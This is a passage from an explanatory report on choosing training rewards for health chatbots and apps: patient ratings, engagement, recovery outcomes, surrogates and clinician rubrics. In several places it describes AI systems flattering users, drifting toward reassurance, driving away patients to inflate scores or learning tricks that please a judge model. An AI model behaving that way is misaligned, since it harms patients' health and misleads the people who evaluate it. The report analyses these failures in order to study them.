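The odds of a five-star rating were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription, after adjustment for diagnosis, visit length and other factors. This corresponds to a difference of about five percentage points, which looks larger as an odds ratio because nearly everyone gave the same answer. Kambam and colleagues question whether the difference is meaningful.

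One-star ratings followed 2.4% of visits without a prescription and 0.1% of visits with an antibiotic, a ratio of about 17 to 1. This difference may matter more in training than it does to a patient. In Chai's experiments, the rare low ratings seemed to carry most of the useful information. A developer who therefore trained a system to avoid one-star ratings would be using the signal that most favours the unnecessary drug.

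Neither study was an experiment, so patients who got an antibiotic may have looked sicker or seen doctors who were more agreeable in other ways. In *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, which covered adults with coughs in several countries, 95% of patients were satisfied, and satisfaction did not differ overall between those who got an antibiotic and those who didn't. But patients who had hoped for one were less satisfied if they left without it. This fits the objection fairly well, since the difference in satisfaction appeared among patients who wanted something that wouldn't help.

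A link between prescriptions and ratings also doesn't show that doctors prescribe to raise their ratings. Martinez believes they have reason to. As Advisory Board (2018) explains, services often rank doctors by percentile, so even the difference between 4.7 and 4.9 stars can matter. But prescribing also saves doctors time, about 20 seconds per appointment in a related study, which would give them a reason to prescribe even without ratings.

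Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, cite more direct evidence that incentives change care: doctors whose pay depends more on patient satisfaction are more likely to order services of little value, such as advanced scans for new back pain. Their own study examined how satisfaction related to later costs and deaths by comparing the most and least satisfied quarters of 51,946 American adults in a national survey. The adults had answered five questions about their care, four of them on how well their doctors communicated.

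In the following year, care for the most satisfied quarter cost 8.8% more, and their prescription drugs cost 9.1% more. Their odds of hospital admission were 12% higher. The researchers had death records for 36,428 of the respondents, of whom 1,396 died over an average follow-up of 3.9 years. After adjustment for age, income, health and earlier use of care, the most satisfied patients died at a rate 26% higher than the least satisfied, with a margin of error from 5% to 53%.

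One explanation is that sick people depend on their doctors and appreciate them more. Fenton and colleagues tested this by leaving out people who had three or more chronic diseases and rated their health as poor. The difference in death rates grew to 44%. *Satisfied to Death* (Friedberg, Safran and Schneider, 2012) suggested that the result might still be spurious, and later analyses gave this view some support.

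Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, reanalyzed the same survey, separating deaths that good medical care can prevent from those it can't. Satisfaction predicted the deaths that care couldn't have prevented, but had no statistically significant link to the preventable ones. If pleasing patients had led to worse care, one would expect the opposite. However, the estimates for preventable deaths were imprecise. In slides from UCLA, the rate of preventable deaths in the two middle quarters of the satisfaction scale was 27% and 28% higher than in the least satisfied quarter, differences that could easily be due to chance. More than half of the respondents also moved to a different quarter within a year, so a single satisfaction score is a poor guide to a person's care.

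Much of the original team then studied the question again in 92,952 people. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019) found no link between satisfaction and death after adjusting only for social factors such as age, sex and income. When the analysis also adjusted for self-rated health, the most satisfied quarter had 57% higher odds of dying within two years. The link appeared only in women.

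The adjustment for reported health could create such a result. Some people may answer every question cheerfully, rating their doctors highly and overstating their own health. Among people who all report "good" health, the more satisfied would then be sicker on average than they said, and more of them would die. Jerant and colleagues likewise point to characteristics of the satisfied women as a possible cause. Other research also counts against a general conflict between satisfaction and good care. RAND's *The Great Patient Experience Survey Myth* (2014) refers to dozens of studies that found either a positive link between patients' ratings and clinical quality or no link.

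The mortality figures therefore support the objection only weakly. The antibiotic studies support it more strongly because they compare ratings with a specific decision by the doctor, and Kambam and colleagues included only conditions for which that decision was almost certainly wrong.

### Users with inconsistent preferences

Ratings at least reflect the user's opinion, whereas usage data only record what the user did, and people often do things they would rather not. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when some guests were hoping he would take it away. He could safely refill an empty salad bowl, because guests who finish the salad probably do want more.

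The model concerns social media, but it applies to any product that offers one item after another, whether videos or a chatbot's replies. It divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead, and in the model its preferences are what the user really wants. The platform wants to maximise system 2's welfare, but it can observe only how long people stay.

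After each item, there is a probability m that system 1 wants another, in which case the user carries on without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. Its interest survives each item with probability q. While it lasts, an item is worth v on average, and the time an item takes would be worth 1 if the user spent it elsewhere. The expected session length and the expected welfare are then:

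- Length = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)
- Welfare = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − m/(1 − m)

The term 1/(1 − q) is the number of items the user wanted, each of which leaves her better off by v − 1. The term m/(1 − m) is the number she consumes after she has had enough, each of which costs her 1. Extra items therefore add to the length of the session and subtract from welfare. With v = 2 and q = 0.75, the figures are:

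| Moreishness (m) | Items she wanted | Extra items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

If m rises any further, a visit will on average leave the user worse off. She foresees this through System 2 and stops opening the app, so her session length drops from eight items to none. Platform staff would see engagement climb steadily until some of their heaviest users quit. They might not see the problem coming, because good content can produce the same rise. If m is 0 and q increases to 0.875, the session also lasts eight items, but the user's welfare is 8 instead of 0.

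Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must either be harder to stop consuming or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An anxiety app that spread a single useful exercise over eight weeks would also fit the second case, even if no one used it compulsively.

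They also say that engagement is a fair guide when none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A platform can check whether these conditions hold by asking users how long they meant to stay, or by seeing whether changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction in surveys. Break reminders, like the pop-up in ChatGPT, should help most where the content is moreish and make little difference elsewhere.

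A health product could go wrong in ways the model leaves out. Users in the model know roughly what a visit is worth to them, which is why they eventually quit. The woman with the headache may believe that reassurance helps her, and may still believe it the next day, so neither her behaviour nor a survey would reveal a conflict. The model also assumes that one session does not change how much the user wants the next, but reassurance may well make her want more of it.

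### Users who want the truth

Defenders of ratings can reply that the objection underrates users. Many people want a doctor or a chatbot to tell them hard truths, and they may leave one that only flatters them. Abhigna Yerabati, who used ChatGPT as a therapist, told it to be brutally honest. If enough users are like her, training on their approval will teach a model to be honest.

Some evidence from medicine supports this. In the service that Kambam and colleagues studied, 92.4% of patients who left without a prescription still gave five stars. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care* reviews trials of ways to reduce prescribing. In one trial, 76.3% of patients in the intervention group were at least very satisfied, compared with 63.2% of the other patients. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*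 found that patients were less satisfied with practices that prescribed few antibiotics, but more satisfied when a clinician gave them information and reassurance.

So a doctor can withhold a useless drug and keep her ratings high, but it is harder to show that her ratings wouldn't drop at all. Kambam and colleagues found that each extra minute of a visit raised the odds of five stars by about 3%. If that figure is taken at face value, a doctor would need 32 more minutes to make up for withholding the antibiotic, and the average visit lasts nine minutes. A chatbot can explain at length at almost no cost, which gives it an advantage if the user keeps reading.

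There is less evidence for the claim that people abandon flatterers. Users of the flattering April 2025 version of ChatGPT were more likely to return daily during testing, but the test was too short to show whether they would have tired of it. Frances and Ruffalo assert that users prefer and demand strong engagement, but they give no figures.

Even if many users want hard truths, the effect on training depends on how many they are and whether the system can recognise them. Suppose a share h of users in the invented example reverse the ratings, giving exposure 4.6 and reassurance 3.4. The average gap in favour of reassurance becomes 1.2 × (1 − 2h). If h is 40%, the gap is 0.24, and a chatbot with one policy for everyone still drifts towards reassurance, but five times more slowly. If h is 60%, the chatbot drifts towards exposure, and users who prefer comfort get the treatment too.

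A chatbot that adapts to each user would learn to challenge or reassure people according to which response each of them rewards, whatever most users prefer. Experiments on trained models have begun to test this possibility. People with health anxiety are likely to reward reassurance, and having many other users who prefer honesty would not protect them.

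## The case for training on patients' recovery

A developer can remove a health AI's incentive to reassure patients by leaving their approval out of the reward. Supporters of outcome targets want the AI to be rewarded only when a patient's health later improves, for example when her GAD-7 anxiety score falls, she goes back to work or she can climb the stairs again.

Training on recovery changes which replies to the woman with the headache are rewarded. The system can set her homework without being penalized if she resents it. It can also be rewarded for referring her to a psychologist who helps her, but only if the developer keeps tracking her recovery after she leaves the app.

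Ending treatment takes one more ingredient. When the reward is improvement alone, a useless extra session costs nothing, so the system has no reason either to hold it or to skip it. A developer can fix this by charging for time:

Reward = improvement − c × hours of treatment

Suppose the developer measures improvement in GAD-7 points and sets c at 0.5. Another hour is worthwhile if it is expected to lower her score by 2 more points. If the expected drop is only 0.2, the system stops. An engagement target would value both hours equally.

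### Deciding how much therapy to give

A trial in American veterans with chronic back pain came close to this arrangement. Cognitive behavioural therapy for pain teaches skills such as pacing, relaxation and planned activity, and aims to restore function as well as reduce pain. But therapists are scarce, and some patients need far less of their time than others. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Newman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reinforcement learning could decide how much therapist time each patient needed.

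The 278 patients were 64 years old on average, and nine in ten were men. All took the same ten-week course, with a handbook and a walking goal set 10% above their average for the previous week. Therapists offered one group a 45-minute phone call every week. Patients in the other group answered a short automated call every day about their steps, sleep, pain, mood and practice of the skills. Each week, a program used those answers to recommend a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call, or a recorded message in which the therapist commented on the patient's figures.

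Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) had named the algorithm, LinUCB, in a protocol with the same title. For each of the three options, LinUCB predicts the reward from the patient's recent state, then adds a bonus that shrinks the more it has tried that option on similar patients. It chooses the option with the highest total. If it predicts 300 extra steps from a short call and adds a bonus of 20, but predicts 280 from a recorded message and adds 60, the patient gets the message, and the program learns more about messages. Because it pools what it learns from everyone, the researchers put 1.4 patients in its group for every one in the other.

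The researchers had planned to use step counts alone as the reward, because a pedometer measures them objectively and the therapy directly aims to get people moving. By the time of the trial, the reward also included how much pain interfered with the patient's life, according to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good* (2022). A panel of clinicians could limit the program's choices. The protocol gives the example of a rule that assigns two long sessions to any patient whose activity falls by more than 20% two weeks in a row.

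The main result was a separate questionnaire, which scores disability from back pain from 0 to 24. Three months after the start, the program's patients scored 0.72 points lower (better) than the others, with a margin from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher. At six months they scored 1.24 points lower, with a margin from 2.48 lower to zero. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than weekly calls. Healio also gives these figures:

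| | Program chose the contact | Weekly 45-minute calls |
|---|---|---|
| Completed every weekly session | 82% | 57% |
| Meaningful fall in disability at six months | 37% | 19% |
| Meaningful fall in pain intensity at six months | 29% | 17% |

The researchers estimated from the mix of session types that the program's patients used about 30% of the therapist time. Their abstract gives the more cautious figure of less than half. Piette said in Neuroscience News that the same clinicians could therefore treat twice as many patients.

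The system learned from steps and reported interference, and patients did at least as well on a disability measure that was not part of its training. This is strong evidence for the training target, because a flawed target would have led to worse results on that measure. The share of patients with meaningful improvement is less convincing evidence that the program was better, since the average differences were small and there were no significant differences in the secondary outcomes. The completion figures are also not directly comparable, because listening to a recorded message takes less effort than a 45-minute call.

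The trial also does not isolate the effect of the learning. A fixed schedule that moved everyone from long calls to short ones might have saved as much time, and answering daily questions about walking for ten weeks may itself have helped patients. Separating these effects would require a third group with the same daily calls but a simple rule in place of the algorithm.

### Rewards that arrive the same day

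HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk, learns from a reward that arrives even sooner. It suggests short walks on the user's phone at most five times a day, and sends nothing if the tracker shows that she is already walking. The reward is the number of steps she takes in the half hour after the app decides whether to send a suggestion. This is a proximal outcome, a result that comes soon after the intervention and that researchers expect to lead to the lasting outcome.

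Counting steps for only half an hour after a suggestion misses a later harm. A fifth suggestion in a day may still produce a few steps, but it can also lead the user to ignore her phone and walk less the next week. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) therefore corrects the reward for the burden of recent suggestions. The algorithm keeps a running count of them, estimates how much another would reduce future steps, and sends one only if the likely gain exceeds that reduction.

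The algorithm decides whether to send a suggestion partly at random, using a method called Thompson sampling. The probability of sending one is roughly the probability, on current evidence, that the gain is larger than the burden. In an invented example, the algorithm's estimate of the gain on weekday mornings is 60 extra steps, with a standard deviation of 60. If the burden is equivalent to 30 steps, it sends the suggestion 69% of the time. After several days of heavy prompting, the burden might rise to 90 steps, and the probability then falls to 31%. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes the same behaviour in the second version of HeartSteps, which updates its estimates for each user every night and prompts users less when they stop responding.

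A larger trial has the comparison groups that the pain study lacked. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* followed 7,711 people who averaged about 5,600 steps a day. Their average daily gains over the month before the study were:

| How the study chose messages | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | +390 | +289 |
| At random | +467 | +353 |
| By fixed rules | +440 | +354 |
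| By reinforcement learning | +676 | +490 |

Learning beat random choice by 209 steps a day in the first month and by 137 in the second. Learning seems to help, but its effect shrank by a third between the two months and was less than a tenth of a standard deviation in the second.

More walking may not bring better health. *AI Applications for Chronic Condition Self-Management* describes a five-week pilot in which a learning system gave ten people with chronic back pain personalized activity advice. They walked 4.9 minutes more a day, but their back pain was no different. Ten people are too few to rule out a benefit, but the pilot shows how a proximal outcome, such as walking time, can improve while the complaint that brought the patient in does not.

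Other plausible proximal outcomes can even be associated with worse recovery, including behavior a therapist would seem to want, such as going back over old lessons in a therapy app. Bernstein, Daniel and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of Skills Review in Smartphone Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, counted how often 26 people did this over eight weeks. Those who went back more often had worse depression at the end, even after adjustment for how depressed they were at the start. Perhaps the people who were struggling needed the lessons again. A system trained to increase these visits would be encouraging a habit that was more common among patients who recovered less.

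HeartSteps could also be turned into an engagement product by changing only its reward. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) lists the user's later step count, feelings about exercise and use of the app as possible rewards for the same system.

### Learning from past patients

A service that already holds records of treatment and recovery can look for which parts of treatment were associated with good results before it experiments on patients. ieso, a British company, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by typed messages, so it has a transcript of every session. Its patients also fill in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 before each session.

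*Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues, 2020) analysed sessions with 14,899 of these patients. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes*, a psychologist first sorted what therapists had written in nearly 300 sessions into 24 categories. A model learned from those examples and labelled the rest. The researchers then examined which categories were associated with reliable improvement, meaning a fall in symptom scores too large to be explained by measurement error.

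More use of "change methods", the techniques that define this therapy, was associated with higher odds of improvement. The odds ratio was 1.11, which would raise an even chance of improving to about 53%. Reviewing homework, setting goals in the first session and agreeing an agenda were also associated with improvement. Talk unrelated to therapy had an odds ratio of 0.89, which would lower an even chance to 47%.

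The same two kinds of talk were associated with engagement in the same directions, with odds ratios of 1.20 and 0.88. Ewbank and colleagues counted patients as engaged if they attended at least two sessions, a low threshold. Still, at that early stage, the talk associated with recovery was also associated with coming back, so a developer who trained on either measure would have learned something similar. Ewbank and colleagues also had no data on whether the improvements lasted.

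ieso has built the findings into a tool for the supervisors who oversee its therapists, according to IEEE EMBS, an engineering society. That is a company's use of a correlation, and it takes a trial to show that supervision of this kind makes more patients recover. Therapists may find it easier to teach techniques to patients who are already improving, while a patient in crisis takes up the session with something else. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, a 2025 review, reports from related work that patients who voiced a wish or commitment to change were also more likely to improve. A chatbot that delivered more change methods to everyone might therefore get less than the records promise.

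A recommender trained to predict outcomes is subject to what epidemiologists call confounding. Poor sleep may predict distress very well even if treating sleep would not change distress. Varidel, An and colleagues (2025), in *Causal AI Recommendation System for Digital Mental Health*, tried to estimate the effects of intervening. They used data from Innowell Fitness, an Australian app that asks about distress, sleep, social support, functioning at work or study, physical activity, nutrition, and alcohol or other drugs. The app grades each as poor, fair or healthy.

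The method uses diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Nobody knows the right diagram for mental health, so the program samples a large number of them in proportion to how well they fit the data, and averages the results. To estimate the effect of treating distress, it removes every arrow that leads into distress at follow-up, sets distress to healthy, and calculates the effect on the other six. It repeats this for each possible target and compares the outcomes with those of doing nothing.

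The comparison needs an explicit utility, which is a rule for how much each result is worth. Varidel and colleagues scored each of seven domains 0 if poor, 0.75 if fair and 1 if healthy, then added the scores. For someone healthy in every domain, the expected total at follow-up was 6.09 without intervention, 6.31 with functioning protected and 6.35 with social support protected. Those two domains were the most likely to worsen. In people with several problems, distress was typically the best target, because reducing it also improved sleep, functioning and social support.

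Writing the utility down exposes a value judgement about how to weigh one severe problem against several milder ones, which a watch-time target hides. Suppose a man's drinking is rated poor and his sleep, diet and exercise are all rated fair. Curing his drinking would improve nothing else, while curing his sleep would also make his diet and exercise healthy. On the main scale, moving from fair to healthy is worth 0.25, so curing his sleep is worth 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. Curing his drinking is worth 1, so the system would recommend that. Varidel and colleagues also tried a scale on which fair is worth 0.5. On that scale, curing his sleep would be worth 1.5, and the system would recommend it instead.

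Their recommender is built on the assumption that an intervention makes the chosen domain healthy. But no app can set a person's distress to a healthy level, and doing so is surely harder than improving her diet. A working system would need to estimate the chance that each exercise succeeds. The arrows come from only two questionnaires per person, so the direction of some of them is a guess. For baseline measures, the data gave a 64% chance that distress affects functioning and a 36% chance that functioning affects distress.

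Lin, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions*, train an algorithm on existing records from All of Us, a large American health research programme. The algorithm uses step counts and repeated blood and body measurements to learn which pattern of daily steps over a period is associated with lower risk of heart and metabolic disease. Disease risk is a target closer to health than the step count itself. But the evidence that the algorithm outperforms competing methods comes from simulations, and people who walk more may differ in many ways that the records don't capture.

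### Late and noisy scores

All these systems depend on somebody reporting how the patient is doing, and the most important reports come late. A developer can work out how many reports are needed with the calculation behind the earlier figure of about 390 people per group for a small difference. The difference between the averages of two groups of n people has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times that error, so each group needs about 15.7/d² people.

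Two versions of a chatbot might differ by 0.2 standard deviations on a symptom questionnaire at week eight. In the invented example of reassurance and exposure, the versions' ratings differed by 1.2 points, which is 1.2 standard deviations if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point.

| What the developer compares | d | Answers needed per group | Users per group if a quarter answer |
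|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms at week eight | 0.2 | 392 | 1,568 |
| Ratings after a conversation | 1.2 | 11 | 44 |

A developer could get a result from the second comparison in a morning. The first takes more than 3,000 users and at least two months, and it measures only the effect of whole courses of treatment. If a course has an effect of 0.5 and ten conversations contribute equally, replacing one conversation changes the result by 0.05, and detecting that change takes 6,280 answers per group. The chatbot in the invented example needed 22 training steps to become more than 90% reassuring. If each step had to wait eight weeks for scores from the previous version, the same 22 steps would take more than three years.

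Imel, Tanana and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning*, studied 20.6 million messages between therapists and 166,644 clients of Talkspace, an American text-counselling service. The content of the messages was only weakly related to change in clients' depression, and much more strongly related to satisfaction and engagement. The multiple correlation, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.46 for satisfaction, 0.43 for weeks of engagement and 0.13 for change on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that omits the PHQ-9's question on suicidal thoughts.

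The squares of these figures give the share of the variation that content accounts for: about 21% for satisfaction, 18% for engagement and under 2% for symptoms. Because the share for satisfaction is twelve times the share for symptoms, a model trained on such transcripts would have much more signal for learning to satisfy clients than for learning to make them better. The share for symptoms is small partly because a change in symptoms also depends on events such as a new job, a divorce or a change of medication, and because measuring it involves the noise in two questionnaires. Therapists' words may matter more than 2% suggests, but a training program would still have to separate their effect from these other influences and the measurement noise.

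### Missing answers

Most users never supply a second score. Of 5,878 people with usable data in the Innowell app, 619 (11%) filled in another questionnaire between one week and six months after the first. *Gender Differences in Trajectories of Depressive Symptoms Among Talkspace Clients* had scores from 15,489 people at week three and 10,240 at week six, and it included only clients who had completed at least two questionnaires.

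At week six, 34% of clients with scores had responded to treatment. If none of the missing third (treating the two groups as the same people) had responded, the true figure would be 23%. If all of them had, it would be 57%. Adding another million clients would not narrow that range if the same share of scores were missing.

Missing answers do the most damage when the reasons for silence differ between treatments. Suppose a developer tries a gentle programme and a demanding one on 100 people each. The demanding programme works well for a minority, and most of the others give up and stop opening the app:

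| | Gentle | Demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Users who improve | 60, by 5 points | 30, by 8 points |
| Users who don't | 40 | 70 |
| True average improvement | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Forms from users who improve | 30 | 15 |
| Forms from the rest | 20 | 7 |
| Average improvement on the forms | 3.0 | 5.5 |

The gentle programme is better, but the forms make the demanding one look almost twice as good. A system trained on these forms would learn to drive away patients it couldn't help, because its average rises when they leave without filling one in. The bias can also run the other way. If people delete an app once they feel well, the forms come mainly from those who are still ill, and the best treatment looks mediocre.

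Statisticians can correct for some of this by weighting. In the demanding group, only one in ten of those who gave up sent a form, so each of their 7 forms can be counted as ten people, and each form from the others as two. That recovers the true average of 2.4. But the developer has to know who gave up, which usage logs can help establish, and has to assume that those who answered resemble those who didn't, which can't be proved from the data. In the Innowell sample, 53% of the people who came back had started with healthy distress scores, compared with 48% of all users, so the two groups already differed on something the app measured.

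Paying for better data is simpler and probably works better. Piette and colleagues noted that patients at greatest risk of missing sessions tend to give the least feedback, though they may most need a change of treatment. Under their protocol, if a patient missed a call, the system would try again after 15 minutes and after an hour, and staff would phone anyone who missed more than half the calls in two weeks. In the trial, the program had the data it needed for 94% of its decisions. The makers of a free app with a million users can't easily phone them all, but they could phone a random sample of a thousand and train on the data from those users.

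### Substitutes for the final score

If recovery comes too late to use directly, developers can try to predict it. A surrogate index, a method from economics, combines several early measures into one forecast of the late outcome. Developers first use data from past patients, for whom both the early measures and the late outcome are known, to fit a formula that predicts one from the other. In a new experiment, they collect only the early measures, use the formula to forecast each patient's outcome, and compare the average forecasts for the two groups.

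For example, past data might show that the fall in PHQ-9 by week twelve is about 0.6 times the fall by week two, plus 0.5 points for each homework task completed per week. If a new version of the app increases the week-two fall from 1.5 to 2.0 points and the number of tasks completed per week from two to three, the index predicts an extra fall of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 points at week twelve. The developer gets this estimate ten weeks early. The estimate also excludes the effects of later unrelated events in patients' lives, so it is less noisy than the real score and fewer patients are needed to compare the two versions.

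The index relies on two strong assumptions. The first is that the new version affects the late outcome only through the early measures in the index. Reassurance violates this assumption if it lowers the week-two score but leaves the patient more dependent on reassurance, because the index would still add 0.6 points for every point of relief. The second is that the formula still holds for new patients and a new product. Awarding points for completed tasks could violate this assumption by encouraging false entries, as with the teenagers' activity logs. The risk grows when a system trains on the index for a long time, and surrogate endpoints have misled doctors often enough that it is more than theoretical.

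A measure that predicts recovery well can still be a poor surrogate for it in training. *Deep learning for the prediction of clinical outcomes in internet-delivered CBT* reports that earlier prediction models were between 55% and 83% accurate, though their methods differed too much for a fair comparison. Therapists can use such forecasts to spot patients who are not improving as expected. But a model may be accurate because it relies on facts that treatment can't change, such as how ill the patient was at the start. A surrogate used for training has to respond to the treatment, and only experiments with full follow-up can confirm that it responds by the right amount.

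Randomised exploration deals with confounding but not with delayed outcomes. The first version of HeartSteps decided at random whether to send each suggestion. It had 37 participants, but up to five decisions a day for 42 days gave as many as 7,770 occasions to compare, and each person served as their own control. The method assumes that an effect appears before the next decision and that trying the worse option does no serious harm. Both assumptions are reasonable for a suggestion to take a walk. But nobody should decide at random whether to give a suicidal user a crisis number, and randomisation can't show which of a hundred replies caused a recovery two months later unless a great many people take part.

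Small experiments also suffer when participants don't use the app. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* reanalysed the HeartSteps data and had to leave out ten of the 37 participants because they had never interacted with the app. Findings can also go out of date. The users, the technology and the messages all changed over four deployments of HeartSteps.

Simulated patients let developers find mistakes before real patients are affected. The HeartSteps researchers built a simulator from the first trial's data and used it to test the algorithm for the second. Piette and colleagues simulated their pain programme years before it ran, and expected 93% of the usual gain in activity with 44% of the therapist time. The real programme seemed to do better on both measures, though a simulated step count is hard to compare with a disability score. They had chosen conservative assumptions,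 and less careful developers could just as easily overestimate a programme's benefits.

Building a simulator from real data requires a previous study. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can supply the data when there is no such study. The researchers took four studies, three on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being, and told five open-weight models to imagine being a user. A prompt might describe someone who is confident about quitting but doesn't think it important, and who has just received a message from a human coach. The model predicted how much effort that person would put into their next activity, from 0 to 10, and how their attitudes would change. The researchers trained a policy on thousands of these predictions, then tested it on a simulation built from real users' data.

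These policies beat simple baselines, and the models predicted users' behaviour about as well as human raters did. Both fell short of real data. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning also made a fairly large difference to the results. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But the 2024 models were predicting effort on the next activity, which is much easier than predicting whether someone will still be anxious in two months.

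## The case for training on clinicians' judgement of the care

A clinical supervisor who reads the transcript of a therapy session can usually say within hours what the therapist did well and what he missed, without waiting for the patient's anxiety score from week eight. Supporters of training on clinicians' ratings want to use this skill because it gives a quick signal that doesn't depend on how pleased the patient was when the conversation ended.

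A psychologist marking the replies to the woman with the headache would probably take off points for a fifth night of reassurance. The psychologist would give points for the suggestion to leave the question open until morning, even if the woman disliked it. Training on patients' own results might lead to the same behaviour, but only after months of waiting for questionnaires that most users never return.

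The case for training on clinicians' judgement depends on two claims. The first is that experts at least roughly agree on what good care looks like in a transcript. The second is that patients who get such care do better than patients who don't. Researchers building chatbots have mostly tested the first claim. The evidence on the second comes largely from studies of human therapists and is less encouraging.

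### Training a chatbot on a therapy rating scale

Supervisors of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) already have a marking scheme, the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. A rater scores a session on 11 skills from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory. The skills include setting an agenda, asking for feedback, pacing the session and agreeing homework. The scale measures fidelity, which combines adherence (whether the therapist uses the methods of the treatment) and competence (how well they fit those methods to the patient).

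Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, turned this scale into a reward for a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B. Training repeats four steps:

1. A language model plays a patient. Its instructions describe one of 13,093 invented people, including the beliefs and automatic thoughts that a CBT therapist would look for.
2. The chatbot holds four separate conversations with this patient. Each has ten turns, five from each side, which Huang and colleagues compare to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.
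3. A larger model, the judge, reads each finished conversation alongside the marking scheme. It scores the skills and flags four kinds of safety error: giving medical opinions or recommending drugs, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or trouble coping with daily life.
4. A program converts the marks into a reward, compares the four conversations, and adjusts the chatbot to make the wording of the better ones more likely.

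The reward for a conversation is:

R = (sum of nine skill scores, each divided by 6) − 0.1 × (number of safety flags)

Huang and colleagues dropped two of the 11 skills, guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques, because their expert raters agreed too little about them. In guided discovery, the therapist uses questions to help patients reach their own conclusions. Many therapists would call both skills central to the treatment. The reward therefore covers the skills that experts can rate consistently, which may not be the ones that matter most. However, the trained chatbot reportedly improved on the two dropped skills as well.

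The safety penalty is surprisingly small. All four safety flags together subtract 0.4 points, while the skills can add as many as 9. One extra mark on a single skill adds 0.17, so a chatbot that ignored a suicidal patient could more than make up for it by scoring one mark higher on agreeing homework. Even so, training with the penalty cut the average rate of safety errors from 0.38 to 0.13, by the judge's marks. Training on skill alone did not make the chatbot any safer, as the rate rose to 0.43.

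Training took about 18,000 simulated sessions, far more than clinicians could have marked. Two CBT-trained practitioners then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which:

| Experts' ratings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine skills (0 to 1) | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Focus on key thoughts or behaviours | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Understanding | 0.26 | 0.67 |
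| Homework | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Average rate of safety errors | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Failure to address a crisis | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Failure to address abuse | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the original scale, average skill rose from 0.9 (almost absent) to 3.4 (slightly better than satisfactory). Before training, the chatbot often fell back on general validation. Afterwards it did more to identify the patient's automatic thoughts and agree on next steps, a change that critics of training on approval would want.

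The judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.56 with theirs, while the experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.58 with one another. The size of the gain is more reassuring, because average skill rose by nearly the same amount on the judge's scores (0.43) as on the experts' (0.42). If the chatbot had mainly learned tricks that worked on the judge, the gain on the judge's scores should have been clearly larger. Huang and colleagues also found that they couldn't raise the judge's scores by adding CBT jargon or making replies longer.

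No real patients took part, and simulated ones can't recover, relapse or stop using the app, so nobody knows whether the trained chatbot would relieve anyone's depression. Developers with bigger models may not need this training to get good scores from the judge. Two models from 2025, o3-mini and Llama 4 Scout, scored 0.65 and 0.61 with only written instructions.

### Marking schemes written by doctors

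A therapy scale uses the same headings for every session, but HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, has separate criteria for each conversation. A group of 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion adds points for something a reply should do or subtracts them for something it shouldn't. A model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible. HealthBench is a test, but a developer can use the same kind of rubric as a reward in training.

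A doctor might give a reply to the headache question 8 points for listing the warning signs, 4 for explaining that tumours cause few headaches, and −6 for telling the user she certainly doesn't have a tumour. A warm reply that explains how few headaches tumours cause and says she certainly has no tumour, but leaves out the warning signs, would earn 4 − 6 = −2 points out of 12, however highly the user rated it. A careful reply would earn all 12. But a doctor who sees only the fifth night's conversation has no reason to add a criterion about the previous four nights, so the careful reply would earn full marks every night.

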